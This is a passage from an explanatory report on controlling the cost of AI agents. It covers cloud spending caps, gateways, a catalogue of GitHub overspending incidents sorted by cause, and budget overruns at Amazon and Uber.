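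A cap can also block requests before spending reaches it. In the forum post *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user of the Gemini API reports being locked out for 15 hours after spending ¥9,089.

Each Google Cloud spending cap applies to a single service in a single project, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, so an agent that calls Gemini and runs its code on Google's servers needs two caps. The first warning comes at 50% of the budget, IT Brief UK reports, and once a cap blocks a service, the block stays until somebody lifts it by hand.

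Most of these limits cover a month, so they don't protect one run from another. A single runaway agent could use all of a $5,000 monthly limit on the second day. Every other program in the same project would then stop working too, which is a good reason to give agents their own project.

The hard limits in the table act during the month, so they avoid Microsoft's objection that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway run because it acts only after the month's total is in. But Microsoft is right that such a limit doesn't show which run spent the money.

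Companies can also send all their model calls through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and the providers. According to Microsoft's comparison, the gateways LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare AI Gateway can stop spending by a user, team or key, while the monitoring tool Langfuse can only record it. Unlike TokenOps, none of the four sets a budget for a single run. If a run uses several keys or providers, a gateway may not be able to link its calls to the same run.

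### Khan's catalogue of overspending

To find out how agents overspend in practice, Khan searched public problem reports on GitHub from 2023 to 2026. The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 projects, and 63 of them are confirmed incidents in which a user reported excessive costs. The other 47 are mostly requests for spending controls, or cases in which a project's developers acknowledged that a control was missing. Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism:

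| What drove up the cost | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Stored data | 13 |
| No working way to set a budget | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Retries were also the most common kind of unbounded loop that Hou and colleagues found in source code. But one call can be expensive without any loop. In one entry, a single image stored as text took up about 254,000 tokens, 31 times what the model could take in. In another, a model that monitored an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in one call.

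The largest single loss, about $2,150, accounts for most of the money in the catalogue. A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a fault in how the program shortens its context. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it.

The catalogue can't show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly for having reports of it, then searched those reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without those words and found possible cases in 12. Only one person classified these cases, often from the title and first comment alone.

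The counts for each mechanism are also approximate. When a second person sorted the 110 entries independently, the agreement score was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements concerned incidents with more than one cause. The two people agreed much more closely on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a comment by the developers, scoring 0.84 on a slightly larger set.

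### Overspending at Amazon and Uber

Company reports involve far larger sums. Amazon spent $1.8 million using Claude to match information about authors with products in its store, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* (2026), which credits the Financial Times. The project failed, and it went 860% over budget without anyone noticing for five months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* adds two smaller overruns, of $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system to speed up deliveries.

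If $1.8 million was the whole cost, the budget was about $190,000. If the project spent at a steady rate over five months, it would have used that up in about 16 days. Even a simple alert might have saved most of the money if somebody had acted on it.

The Next Web blames the overspending on using an expensive model by default and leaving cost controls off. Neither account says that an agent got stuck repeating itself, so the case isn't evidence of a runaway repair loop. Amazon told PYMNTS (*Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*) that these were "small, isolated examples" and didn't reflect how its teams use AI. But its engineers were working on automatic controls for future projects, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*.

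A few months into 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that the company's AI budget for the whole year was "blown away already" (Bratton, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Uber had urged staff to use AI tools as much as possible and had ranked its software engineers by how much they used them (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). A cap on each run might not have kept Uber within its budget, because thousands of ordinary runs can exhaust a budget even if none goes wrong.

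Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber lets each employee spend up to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. An employee who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month.

In August, Naga wrote that Uber's cost per token had fallen while four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools. Naga credited better prompt caching, different default models and letting engineers see what they spend per hour, and said Uber had not restricted access. Rogelberg notes that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before.

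Cost per token is a poor guide to the size of the bill because cached tokens are so cheap. Extending the run in the earlier example from 40 turns to 80 lowers the average price of an input token by 11% but raises the total input cost to 2.7 times what it was.
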